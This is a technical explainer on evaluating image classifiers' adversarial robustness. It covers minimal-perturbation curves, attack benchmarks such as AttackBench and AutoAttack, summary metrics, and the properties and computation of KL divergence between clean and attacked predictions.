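Measurements in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) fit this relationship. Against a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, the basic iterative method (BIM) had a median L∞ distance of 0.030, just below 8/255. The model's accuracy at 8/255 was 48.3%, just below half. Adding momentum to the attack gave a median of 0.032 and an accuracy of 50.9%.

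The mean also has a place on the curve. For a single image, the indicator in the formula is 1 from zero up to r(x) and 0 after that, so the area under it is r(x). Averaging over all images gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(x_n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^\infty \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_n) > \varepsilon\big]\, d\varepsilon = \int_0^\infty \text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

The mean minimal perturbation equals the area under the robustness curve if images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation count as zero. If the tester leaves those images out, the mean is the area divided by the clean accuracy.

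### When two curves cross

Suppose a tester measures the minimal perturbations of five images on two invented models, in units of 1/255.

| | Minimal perturbations | Accuracy at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 12/255 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 9 | 8.6 |
| Model B | 0, 3, 5, 16, 22 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 5 | 9.2 |

Model A is ahead at 4/255 and 8/255 and has the higher median. Model B is ahead from 10/255 upwards and has the higher mean because two of its images are very hard to attack. The area under A's curve is 6 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2, or 8.6, which matches its mean.

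Real models can swap ranks in the same way. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested small CIFAR-10 networks at three L∞ budgets. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
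| Training on a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training that also rewards wide margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Training for wide margins under several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training gave the best result at 1/255 but the worst result of the four robust methods at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that testing at more budgets does not entirely remove the problem. For any two lists of budgets that don't overlap, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier wins at every budget on the first list and the other wins at every budget on the second.

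*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had already proposed reporting whole curves. But 12 of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues collected from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 used a single budget. The shape of a curve can also suggest that a developer tuned a model to the test. On two datasets, the curves of models trained for a budget of 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1, possibly because training had pushed the errors just past the tested distance.

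### How attacks search for the smallest perturbation

If a two-class model's score is a weighted sum, the size of the minimal perturbation is exactly the score's distance from the threshold divided by the dual norm of the weights, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range. In the earlier example, with weights of 4, −1 and 8 and a score 2 above the threshold, the minimum is 2/13 (0.154) under L∞, 2/9 (0.222) under L2 and 2/8 (0.25) under L1.

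Changing the norm therefore multiplies all of a linear model's distances by the same constant, so its curve keeps its shape. But the constant differs between models, and Risse and colleagues point out that two linear models' curves can cross under one norm and not under another.

DeepFool, an early attack for deep networks, applies the linear formula repeatedly. For each wrong class i, it estimates the L2 distance to the boundary where that class would overtake the correct one:

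$$d_i \approx \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_i)\|_2}$$

DeepFool moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. The cat photograph from the first section had logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog, so cat leads dog by 2 and frog by 4. If the gradients of those gaps had lengths of 5 and 20, dividing each gap by its gradient's length would give estimated distances of 0.4 and 0.2. DeepFool would then move the image toward the frog boundary, even though dog has the higher score.

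DeepFool is fast because it stops at the first wrong label, but it doesn't then search for a smaller perturbation. On the PGD-trained model, Dong and colleagues found a median distance of 0.040 with DeepFool and 0.030 with BIM, so DeepFool overestimated the median by at least about a third.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack turns the two aims, a wrong label and a small change, into one quantity to minimise. In its untargeted form, this is

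$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i,\; 0\Big)$$

The second term is positive while the correct class scores higher than every other class, and zero otherwise. If the constant c is too small, the attack keeps the perturbation small but leaves the label correct. If c is too large, the perturbation may be larger than necessary. The attack therefore runs several times with different values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that changes the label. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, it writes each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and adjusts w, which can take any value.

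In 2026 Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD, the strongest part of AutoAttack on many models, to search for minimal perturbations. Their version gives each image its own perturbation budget, starting from a linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The budget shrinks towards the smallest successful distance so far when a step produces an error, and grows otherwise. These changes get smaller as the attack proceeds. The rest of the search works much as in Auto-PGD.

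A tester can also run a fixed-budget attack at different budgets and search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. Dong and colleagues did this for BIM.

Like accuracy under attack, the distances these methods find are upper bounds, since a smaller perturbation might also work. The measured curve is therefore on or above the true one at every budget. The gap can be very large. Dong and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. Its median distance was 0.293 under an attack that estimated gradients from the model's outputs, but only 0.018 under BIM with full access to the model.

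Scionis and colleagues use this one-sided error to save computation. If a new model's curve under an attack that uses little computation is below an older model's curve under one that uses a lot, more computation can only lower the new model's curve further. The tester can then reject the new model early, unless there is reason to think the older model's curve is also too high.

### Which attacks come closest?

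Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. They took the smallest distance that any attack found for each image and drew a reference curve from these distances. An attack's score for one model is

$$\frac{a_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{a_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

where $a_0$ is clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas up to $\varepsilon_0$ under the attack's curve and the reference curve. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%.

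On CIFAR-10 under L2, DDN, which searches for minimal perturbations directly, and Auto-PGD with a search over budgets tied for the top average score of 92.9%. A good fixed-budget attack can therefore measure minimal distances as well as a specialised one. Two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6% and 32.3%. No attack scored 100%, so combining several would still improve the estimate.

An attack's score also depends on the software used to run it. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% under L1 in its original code and 25.6% in another library. That library defaults to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the search reached smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L2, the original code scored 36.2% with a cross-entropy loss, while a third library's version scored 95.9% with the logit-ratio loss from AutoAttack. A median distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing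 the attack, the code and the amount of computation.

### Averaging only the successes

If an attack finds no error on some images, averaging the distances over only the others can make the attack look better than it is. Suppose an attack on model B finds the true minimum for the first three images and nothing for the last two. The average over its successes is (0 + 3 + 5)/3, or about 2.7, while the true mean over all five images is 9.2. Model B then looks much less robust than it is, and the attack looks stronger than one that finds the minimum for all five.

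In the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, the least successful L2 attack on CIFAR-10 caused errors on only 38.3% of images, even with no limit on distance. The mean distance over those images would leave out most of the test set, and probably the most robust part of it.

When an attack fails on an image, it is safest to record the distance as infinite, because the attack has found no upper bound. The image then counts as correct at every budget on the curve, and the median is still meaningful if the attack succeeds on more than half the images. The mean is infinite unless the tester caps all distances at some $\varepsilon_{\max}$. The capped mean equals the area under the curve up to $\varepsilon_{\max}$.

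Leaving out the images that the model misclassifies before any perturbation has the opposite effect. For model B, it raises the mean from 9.2 to 11.5, so the mean no longer reflects the model's poor clean accuracy.

### What full curves have shown

Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 models, eight each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and, separately, against the number of attack steps or queries. The second kind of curve distinguishes a model that fails after 10 steps from one that withstands 100.

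Their clearest reversal was between the PGD-trained model and one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Under BIM at 8/255, the TRADES model had the higher accuracy (56.8% against 48.3%) and the larger median distance (0.037 against 0.030). Neither of these usual summaries showed the reversal: under white-box attacks, the TRADES model was still ahead at a budget of 0.05 but behind at 0.15. However, 0.15 is about 38/255, which is large enough to change what a CIFAR-10 image shows, so the reversal may matter little in practice.

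The median can also hide differences that accuracy shows. Two other CIFAR-10 defences both had a median of 0.008 under BIM, but their accuracies at 8/255 were 3.2% and 12.2%.

Rankings of newer models also depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places. Some of these moves may reflect small differences in accuracy, since the models' accuracy curves get closer together as they approach zero.

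### The case against a single preset budget

In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Liang, Liang and colleagues argue that testers should measure the minimal perturbation, which they call the robustness radius, instead of robust accuracy at a preset ε. They found no rigorous justification for the customary values of ε, and a model that is more accurate than another at one ε may be less accurate at a different one. They suggest that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy may be an example of this, since an ordinary model does best at ε = 0 and an adversarially trained one does best at the customary ε.

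A preset budget can also be too large to be informative. Liang and colleagues measured distances inside a neural network instead of between pixels, and estimated the radius for 85 ImageNet images. Every radius was much smaller than the budget of 0.5 that earlier work had used with this distance. A sufficiently strong attack at that budget would fool the model on every image, so the test could not reveal small differences in robustness between models.

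They also argue that when the budget is much larger than the radius, many different perturbations cause an error, some concentrated on a few pixels and others spread over the whole image. Different attacks and losses tend to find different kinds, so measuring robust accuracy reliably requires a varied set of attacks. The radius, however, is the same whichever of several equally small perturbations an attack finds.

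That advantage holds only if the attack finds the true minimum. In practice, an attack can stop at a perturbation larger than necessary, and Cinà and colleagues found that different attacks often return different distances. A tester who measures the radius therefore still needs several attacks, but the radii preserve more information, because the tester can use them to calculate robust accuracy at any budget and identify the images on which a model is weakest.

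### Summaries of the whole curve

A curve is hard to use in a ranking, so several groups have proposed reducing it to one number. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, count the area only while accuracy is high enough for the model to be useful:

$$\mathrm{EVP}(\tau) = \int_0^{D_\tau} \text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

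Here τ is the lowest acceptable accuracy, and $D_\tau$ is the budget at which accuracy falls below it. With τ = 50%, model A from the invented example scores 8.0 and model B scores 3.6, so A ranks above B despite its lower mean. With τ = 0, the score is the mean minimal perturbation.

The result now depends on τ instead of ε. In a comparison of four CIFAR-10 models, the ordinary model did best when τ was above about 95%, and a model trained at an L2 budget of 0.25 did best between 85% and 95%. At lower thresholds, models trained at larger budgets did best. The threshold at least has a practical meaning. McCoppin and colleagues give the example of a mail sorter whose mistakes cost more than it saves once its error rate exceeds 5%. Their default formula is less convincing, because it sets τ at only 1.7% for 1,000 classes. The score also weights all perturbation sizes equally, which may not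 match what an attacker would do.

Adversarial hypervolume, from Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, replaces accuracy with confidence. For each budget up to a preset maximum, the tester looks for the perturbation that makes the probability $p_y$ of the correct class as low as possible, and records

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 + \frac{\log p_y}{\log K}\Big)$$

where K is the number of classes. The value is 1 when the model is certain of the correct class and 0 when $p_y$ is at or below 1/K. The hypervolume is approximately the average of these values over the budgets. The weaker attack on the cat photograph in the first section lowers the value from 0.87 to 0.37, a change that accuracy would miss.

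But a more confident model can score higher than a more robust one. Under L∞, Guo and colleagues gave a score of 0.702 to a model with 72.35% robust accuracy and 0.750 to one with 60.27%. Multiplying a model's logits by a constant would change its hypervolume without changing any label or minimal perturbation. The method also assumes that PGD finds the worst perturbation at every budget, which it often doesn't.

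Scionis and colleagues' Defense Optimality Index divides the area under a model's curve by the area for an imaginary best model, whose minimal perturbation for each image is the largest of any model in the comparison. The top CIFAR-10 model under L∞ scored 87.7% and the next 83.8%, although the second was more accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255 (67.8% versus 66.5%). The index needs no preset budget, but a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Like any area under a curve, it also doesn't show at which perturbation sizes a model is strong.

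### When a fixed budget is the better choice

A fixed budget is appropriate when the threat model gives a reason for one, such as a limit beyond which a perturbation could change the correct label. The mean minimal perturbation has no such limit, so Model B gets credit for an image that withstands changes of up to 22/255, even if changes that large would alter the correct label. Risse and colleagues, who favour curves, agree that testers still need a way to judge which perturbations are small, especially when curves cross.

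Fixing the perturbation size is also sensible for comparing a model with published results at the same budget. AutoAttack is still hard to beat for this purpose under L∞. At the usual L∞ budgets, the strongest combination of minimal-perturbation attacks that Scionis and colleagues built matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of 13 models, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. Under L2, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13. AutoAttack can also need much less compute on weak models, because it breaks most images early.

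AutoAttack is also the safer choice if a defence may be masking its gradients, because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. The attacks that Scionis and colleagues combined all rely on gradients, as do those in AttackBench.

Finally, a minimal perturbation moves the image just across the decision boundary, where the correct class and a wrong one have almost equal scores, so it shows little about how confident the model's errors could become. To measure how far the predicted probabilities can move, a tester has to fix the perturbation size and let the attack use all of it.

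## What does KL divergence between predictions measure?

An attack that uses its whole budget can change a model's probabilities a great deal and still leave the label alone. KL divergence measures the change in the probabilities. For two distributions P and Q over the same K classes, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For each class, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It then averages these logarithms, using the probabilities in P as weights.

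Suppose a classifier assigns another photograph of a cat logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog, and an attack changes them to 2, 1.5 and 0. The label is still "cat". With the clean prediction as P and the attacked prediction as Q, the calculation is:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probability p | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 1 |
| Attacked probability q | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | 1 |
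| log(p/q) | 0.489 | −2.011 | −1.511 | |
| p × log(p/q) | 0.458 | −0.094 | −0.026 | 0.338 |

The result is 0.338 nats. One bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, so using base-2 logarithms gives 0.488 bits. This means that a code designed for Q uses an average of 0.488 extra bits per outcome when the outcomes follow P.

### Zero, infinity and small changes

Single terms of the sum can be negative, as the dog and frog terms are here, but the total can't be. The reason is that log t is never larger than t − 1. With t = q/p, this gives

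$$-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\Big(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\Big) = \sum_i q_i - \sum_i p_i = 0$$

KL is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The logits may still differ, since adding 10 to all of them leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) attributes a modest result to this loss of information. Adding a KL term to its training method to keep clean and attacked softmax predictions close improved performance only slightly. A version that also compared the overall strength of the evidence performed better.

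KL is infinite if any class has zero probability in Q but nonzero probability in P. A class with zero probability in P adds nothing to the divergence, whatever its probability in Q. For example, the divergence from a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) to one of (1, 0) is infinite, but the divergence in the opposite order is 0.693 nats. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so KL between two softmax predictions is finite unless the computer rounds a tiny probability down to zero.

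Small changes in a prediction produce very small divergences. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, shows that when P and Q are close, the sum is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{2p_i}$$

so halving a small change in the probabilities divides KL by about four. In the cat example, an attack that moved the logits only half as far, to 3, 1.25 and 0, would produce a KL of 0.060 nats, less than a fifth of the full 0.338.

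The half-way point also shows that KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense. The divergence from there to the fully attacked prediction is 0.135 nats, which brings the sum of the two halves to 0.195, but the divergence for the whole change is 0.338. A true distance between two points is never greater than the sum of the distances through a third point. KL can break this rule, so a tester can't bound the KL of a whole attack by adding up the KL of its steps.

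### Why the order of the predictions matters

Swapping the two predictions changes the divergence from 0.338 to 0.537 nats, mostly because of the dog class. The clean prediction gives "dog" a weight of only 0.047, so the increase in its probability hardly affects the first figure. In the reverse order, its weight is 0.348 and it contributes 0.700 nats, which the negative cat term partly offsets.

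Clean-to-attacked KL mainly measures the loss of probability from classes that originally had high probability. Attacked-to-clean KL is much more sensitive to probability added to classes that originally had almost none. Suppose a model has only two classes, and an attack raises the wrong class's probability from one in a million to 10%. Clean-to-attacked KL is then 0.105 nats and attacked-to-clean KL is 1.056 nats. If the wrong class had started at one in a billion, clean-to-attacked KL would still be 0.105 nats, but attacked-to-clean KL would be 1.747 nats.

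*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) relies on this difference when it compares a trained language model with its original version. Training can introduce outputs that the original model would almost never produce. If these make up a share ε of the trained model's outputs, the divergence weighted by the original model grows by at most about ε, however strange they are. The paper therefore weights the divergence by the trained model.

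Many papers call the two orders forward and reverse KL. In Amos's usage, forward KL puts the fixed reference distribution first. If the clean prediction is the reference, forward KL is the clean-to-attacked order.

### Three comparisons in a robustness test

A tester can compare the attacked prediction with the clean one, in either order, or with the correct label. A one-hot label serves as a distribution with all its probability on the correct class. The terms for wrong classes vanish, and

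$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{label}\,\|\,Q) = 1 \cdot \log\frac{1}{q_y} = -\log q_y$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

| Comparison | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean to attacked | 0.338 | 0.488 |
| Attacked to clean | 0.537 | 0.774 |
| Label to attacked | 0.555 | 0.801 |
| Attacked to label | Infinite | Infinite |

The last comparison is useless because the label gives zero probability to dogs and frogs.

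KL divergence from the label reflects both the effect of the attack and any error the model was already making, which in this example was 0.066 nats. KL divergence from the clean prediction isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it does not show whether the prediction got better or worse. If a perturbation corrects a wrong prediction, KL from the clean prediction is positive even though KL from the label falls.

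Cross-entropy can also compare two predictions, and it is then not the same as KL. As Amos sets out, it equals KL plus the entropy of the first distribution:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) - \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

For the cat image, the cross-entropy from the clean to the attacked prediction is 0.61 nats, the sum of the KL divergence (0.34) and the entropy of the clean prediction (0.27). With no perturbation, the cross-entropy would still be 0.27, so a tester who reports it as a measure of change has to subtract the entropy. The entropy doesn't depend on the perturbation, so an attacker who maximises either cross-entropy or KL divergence finds the same image.

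### KL as the loss for an attack

KL measured after an attack is a lower bound on the largest KL possible within the perturbation budget, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attack designed to change the label may miss a perturbation that changes the probabilities more, so an attacker looking for the largest KL has to maximise KL itself. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) describes both versions of PGD, one using the gradient of the cross-entropy with the label and the other using the gradient of the KL from the clean prediction.

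The KL version of the attack can't start from the original image. The gradient of KL(P‖Q) with respect to the attacked logits is q − p, which is zero there because the two predictions are equal, so the attacker has no direction to follow. Starting from a slightly altered copy avoids this. For cross-entropy with the label, the gradient is q minus the one-hot label, which is nonzero at the original image unless the model already gives the label probability 1.

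The KL version of PGD comes from TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced to balance clean and robust accuracy. It minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term penalises any change in the prediction caused by a perturbation within the budget, and a larger β gives this term more weight. *SORA* (2026) uses β = 6 on CIFAR-10 and ten steps of PGD to find δ.

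Papers differ in how they order the two predictions in the TRADES penalty. *SORA*, *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) and *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) put the clean prediction first. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked prediction first. For the same pair of cat predictions, the two orders give values that differ by 59%, so a reported KL is ambiguous unless its order is stated.

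*THAT* (2021) criticises the use of the TRADES penalty on problems with many classes, arguing that the many low-probability classes come to dominate the sum. How much they dominate depends on their combined probability. If 999 wrong ImageNet classes share 10% of the probability and an attack halves each of them, their terms add 0.07 nats to the clean-to-attacked KL. If they share 60%, their terms add 0.42 nats. The objection therefore matters most for underconfident models, and Croce and colleagues found that robust models tend to be underconfident.

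### The smallest KL that can change the label

A small enough divergence guarantees that the label hasn't changed. The limit is the divergence between the clean prediction and the closest attacked prediction in which another class is as probable as the original top class.

Let $p_1$ be the clean probability of the top class, $p_2$ that of the runner-up, and s their sum. KL splits into three non-negative parts. One measures any change in the total probability of the leading pair, another measures changes among the remaining classes, and the third measures the change in how the pair divides its total. Only the third has to be positive for the label to change. The cheapest way to change the label therefore leaves the pair's total and all the other classes alone, and divides s equally between the two leaders. This gives

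$$\mathrm{KL}_{\min} = p_1 \log\frac{2p_1}{s} + p_2 \log\frac{2p_2}{s}$$

At this point the two classes tie, and any further shift toward the runner-up makes it the predicted class. Switching the prediction to a class with a lower clean probability than the runner-up requires a larger KL divergence.

For the cat photograph, s is 0.983, so the closest tie is (0.491, 0.491, 0.017). Its divergence from the clean prediction is

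$$0.936 \log\frac{0.936}{0.491} + 0.047 \log\frac{0.047}{0.491} = 0.494 \text{ nats}$$

when calculated with unrounded probabilities. A tie with "frog" would need 0.575. The attack produced only 0.338 nats, so it can't have changed the label, and someone who knew only the clean prediction and the KL could work this out.

A divergence above the limit doesn't prove that the label changed. An attacked prediction of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has a KL of 0.660 nats and still gives the label "cat". No KL value guarantees a change of label, because KL grows without limit as the probability of "frog" approaches zero, even if the label stays "cat".

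The limit also differs between images. The first cat photograph had a closer runner-up, with clean logits of 4, 2 and 0, and its limit is 0.323 nats. The weaker attack on it reached 0.30 nats and left the label unchanged, while the stronger one reached 0.56 nats and changed it.

In the attacked-to-clean order, the limit is higher. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a general version for a family of divergences that includes KL as a limiting case. They showed that the closest attacked prediction with a different label is again one where the two leaders tie, and then solved for the remaining probabilities. For KL itself, the result is

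$$\mathrm{KL}_{\min} = -\log\Big(1 - \big(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2}\big)^2\Big)$$

*CRFL* (2021), a defence for models that many parties train jointly, gives this formula, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) derives the same one. For the cat, the limit is 0.833 nats, and the attack's 0.537 is again below it. The closest tie with the KL arguments in this order is (0.480, 0.480, 0.039), which softmax produces if both leading logits move to their average of 2.5.

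The gap between the two limits widens as the model becomes more confident. If the clean prediction is 0.9999 against 0.0001, moving it to a tie gives a KL divergence of 0.692 nats in the clean-to-attacked order and 3.91 in the reverse. The reverse limit can grow without bound, but the clean-to-attacked limit never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693, so even the most confident prediction can flip at a clean-to-attacked KL of about 0.7.

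### Pinsker's inequality

KL is hard to interpret directly, since few people have a feel for 0.338 nats. Total variation distance is easier. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any class or group of classes, and equals

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

In the example it is 0.362, which is the probability that "cat" lost and the other two classes gained. Pinsker's inequality bounds it in terms of KL:

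$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

A KL divergence of 0.338 nats means that the probability of any class or group of classes changed by at most 0.411. KL in either direction gives a valid bound, but the attacked-to-clean value of 0.537 nats gives a looser one of 0.518.

Pinsker's inequality also gives a simple test for whether the label can change. Closing the gap $p_1 - p_2$ between the top class and the runner-up takes a total variation of at least half that gap, so the label can't change if KL is below $(p_1-p_2)^2/2$, whichever prediction comes first. For the cat, this threshold is 0.396 nats. The exact clean-to-attacked limit of 0.494 is higher because Pinsker's inequality doesn't use the individual probabilities.

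For large divergences the bound becomes useless. Total variation can't exceed 1, and Pinsker's bound reaches 1 at a KL of 2 nats. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points this out and lists an alternative, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}}$$

This bound stays below 1 for any finite KL. It is tighter than the other bound when the KL exceeds about 1.6 nats, and looser below that. For the cat, it gives 0.536.

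Sources differ in how they define total variation and in the units they use for KL, which can cause errors. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) defines total variation without the factor of one half, so its values run from 0 to 2 and the inequality has a different constant. The formula above assumes that KL is in nats, while *On f-Divergences* (2018) includes a factor of log e to allow for other units. A tester with a KL in bits has to multiply it by 0.693 before using the formula.

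### Total variation, Jensen-Shannon and Rényi divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever prediction comes first. It is the mean of the KL divergences of P and Q from their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$. For each class, M is at least half of P and at least half of Q, so the ratios P/M and Q/M inside the logarithms can't exceed 2, and the divergence can't exceed ln 2.

Rényi divergence is a family with an order α, which sets how strongly the largest ratios between probabilities count:

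$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \sum_i p_i^{\alpha} q_i^{1-\alpha}$$

Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that it never decreases as α rises. From the clean to the attacked prediction for the cat, it is 0.217 nats at order 1/2, 0.338 at order 1 and 0.430 at order 2. At infinite order, it depends only on the largest ratio of clean to attacked probability and equals log(0.936/0.574), or 0.489 nats.

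| Measure | Same in both orders? | Range | Clean to attacked | Attacked to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Yes | 0 to 1 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| Jensen-Shannon | Yes | 0 to 0.693 nats | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| KL | No | 0 to infinity | 0.338 | 0.537 |
| Rényi, order 2 | No | 0 to infinity | 0.430 | 1.196 |

Total variation is the easiest to explain, but it treats a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 like a fall from 0.01 to zero. KL is highly sensitive to the second change, which matters if someone later relies on the model's small probabilities. Jensen-Shannon suits comparisons where neither prediction is the natural reference. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* uses it to compare the predictions for two attacked images made from different random alterations of the same picture. The paper uses this comparison alongside the TRADES penalty, which compares clean and attacked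 predictions. Rényi divergence is more common in proofs, such as Li and colleagues' guarantee for classifiers that add random noise to their input.

### Computing KL from logits

The formula invites a tester to compute the probabilities first and then take their logarithms. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this fails for confident models. If a class has a logit 200 below the top one, its softmax probability rounds to zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. Computing the logarithms directly from the logits avoids this:

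$$\log p_i = (z_i - z_{\max}) - \log \sum_j e^{z_j - z_{\max}}$$

Most libraries provide this function as log-softmax. For clean logits of 4, 1 and 0, subtracting the maximum gives 0, −3 and −4. The exponentials of these values add up to 1.068, whose logarithm is 0.066. Subtracting 0.066 from each value gives log-probabilities of −0.066, −3.066 and −4.066. A class whose logit is 200 below the maximum gets a log-probability of about −200 instead of minus infinity.

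*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) identifies two rounding errors that log-softmax does not remove. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes when a model is very confident, as described in the first section, and subtracting two almost equal predictions leaves mostly rounding error. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) found that the first paper's fix produced invalid gradients for extremely large logits, where the standard PyTorch version gave zeros.

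Near-equality affects KL values as well as gradients. If an attack changes the cat logit by only 0.0001, the true KL is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, but rounding a single 32-bit log-probability can shift the sum by about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The computed divergence may even come out negative, hence the title of *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), which calls this kind of error mostly silent. Amos avoids the cancellation by rewriting the sum as

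$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \big(e^{s_i} - 1 - s_i\big) \qquad \text{where} \quad s_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

The added terms sum to zero, so they leave the total unchanged while making every term nonnegative. The method also requires evaluating $s_i$ and the bracket carefully, and Amos warns that his implementation can overflow when the predictions are far apart. Rounding errors are negligible for a strong attack that changes KL by tenths of a nat, but they matter for tiny perturbations and very stable models, where 64-bit arithmetic is a simple precaution.

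Mistakes in calling a library function are usually larger. PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, a common choice, differs from the mathematical notation in several ways:

- The first argument is Q and the second is P. For clean-to-attacked KL, the tester passes the attacked prediction first. Swapping the two gives 0.537 for the cat instead of 0.338.
- The first argument must contain log-probabilities, while the second contains ordinary probabilities by default. Passing ordinary probabilities for both gives −0.829, which is at least obviously wrong.
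- The default averaging option, "mean", divides by the number of classes as well as the number of images. For the cat it returns 0.113. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the result is a thousand times too small.
- The option "batchmean" divides only by the number of images and gives the correct average. The option "none" returns the separate term for each class, and the tester adds these up to get one KL per image.

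### Summarising a whole test set

KL has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate the mean. Suppose an attack on 100 images produces a KL of 0.1 nats on 95 of them and 15 nats on the other five. The mean is 0.845 nats, and almost 90% of it comes from the five images. A second model with a KL of 0.8 nats on every image has a slightly lower mean, although the attackshifted its typical prediction much more. The median reflects this difference, at 0.1 nats for the first model and 0.8 for the second.

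A model that makes confident errors can produce large values like 15, and their size depends partly on the scale of its logits. These values also make the mean imprecise. The first model's mean has a standard error of about 0.33 nats, so another sample of 100 images could easily give a mean of 0.5 or 1.2.

A single large KL can also dominate some robustness scores. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) adds random noise to a model's internal features, averages the KL from the clean to the noisy predictions, and scores the model as $e^{-\kappa \cdot \text{mean KL}}$, where κ is a constant and a score of 1 means perfect stability. With κ = 1, ten predictions with a KL of 0.01 nats each give a score of 0.99. If one of them has a KL of 20 nats instead, the score drops to 0.13.

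A tester should therefore record each image's KL and report the median and upper quantiles, such as the 90th and 99th percentiles, along with the mean. For the first model in the example, the 90th percentile is 0.1 and the 99th is 15, so the predictions barely change on most images but change drastically on a few.

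## How does distance at the input bound divergence at the output?

For an arbitrary classifier, an Lp budget does not limit the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, because the prediction can change arbitrarily steeply between two nearby images. For very small perturbations, however, KL is a quadratic function of the perturbation δ that a tester can compute from the model's gradients. If a classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, the L2 norm of δ bounds the KL between the clean and attacked votes, even for large perturbations.

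### Why small perturbations have a quadratic effect

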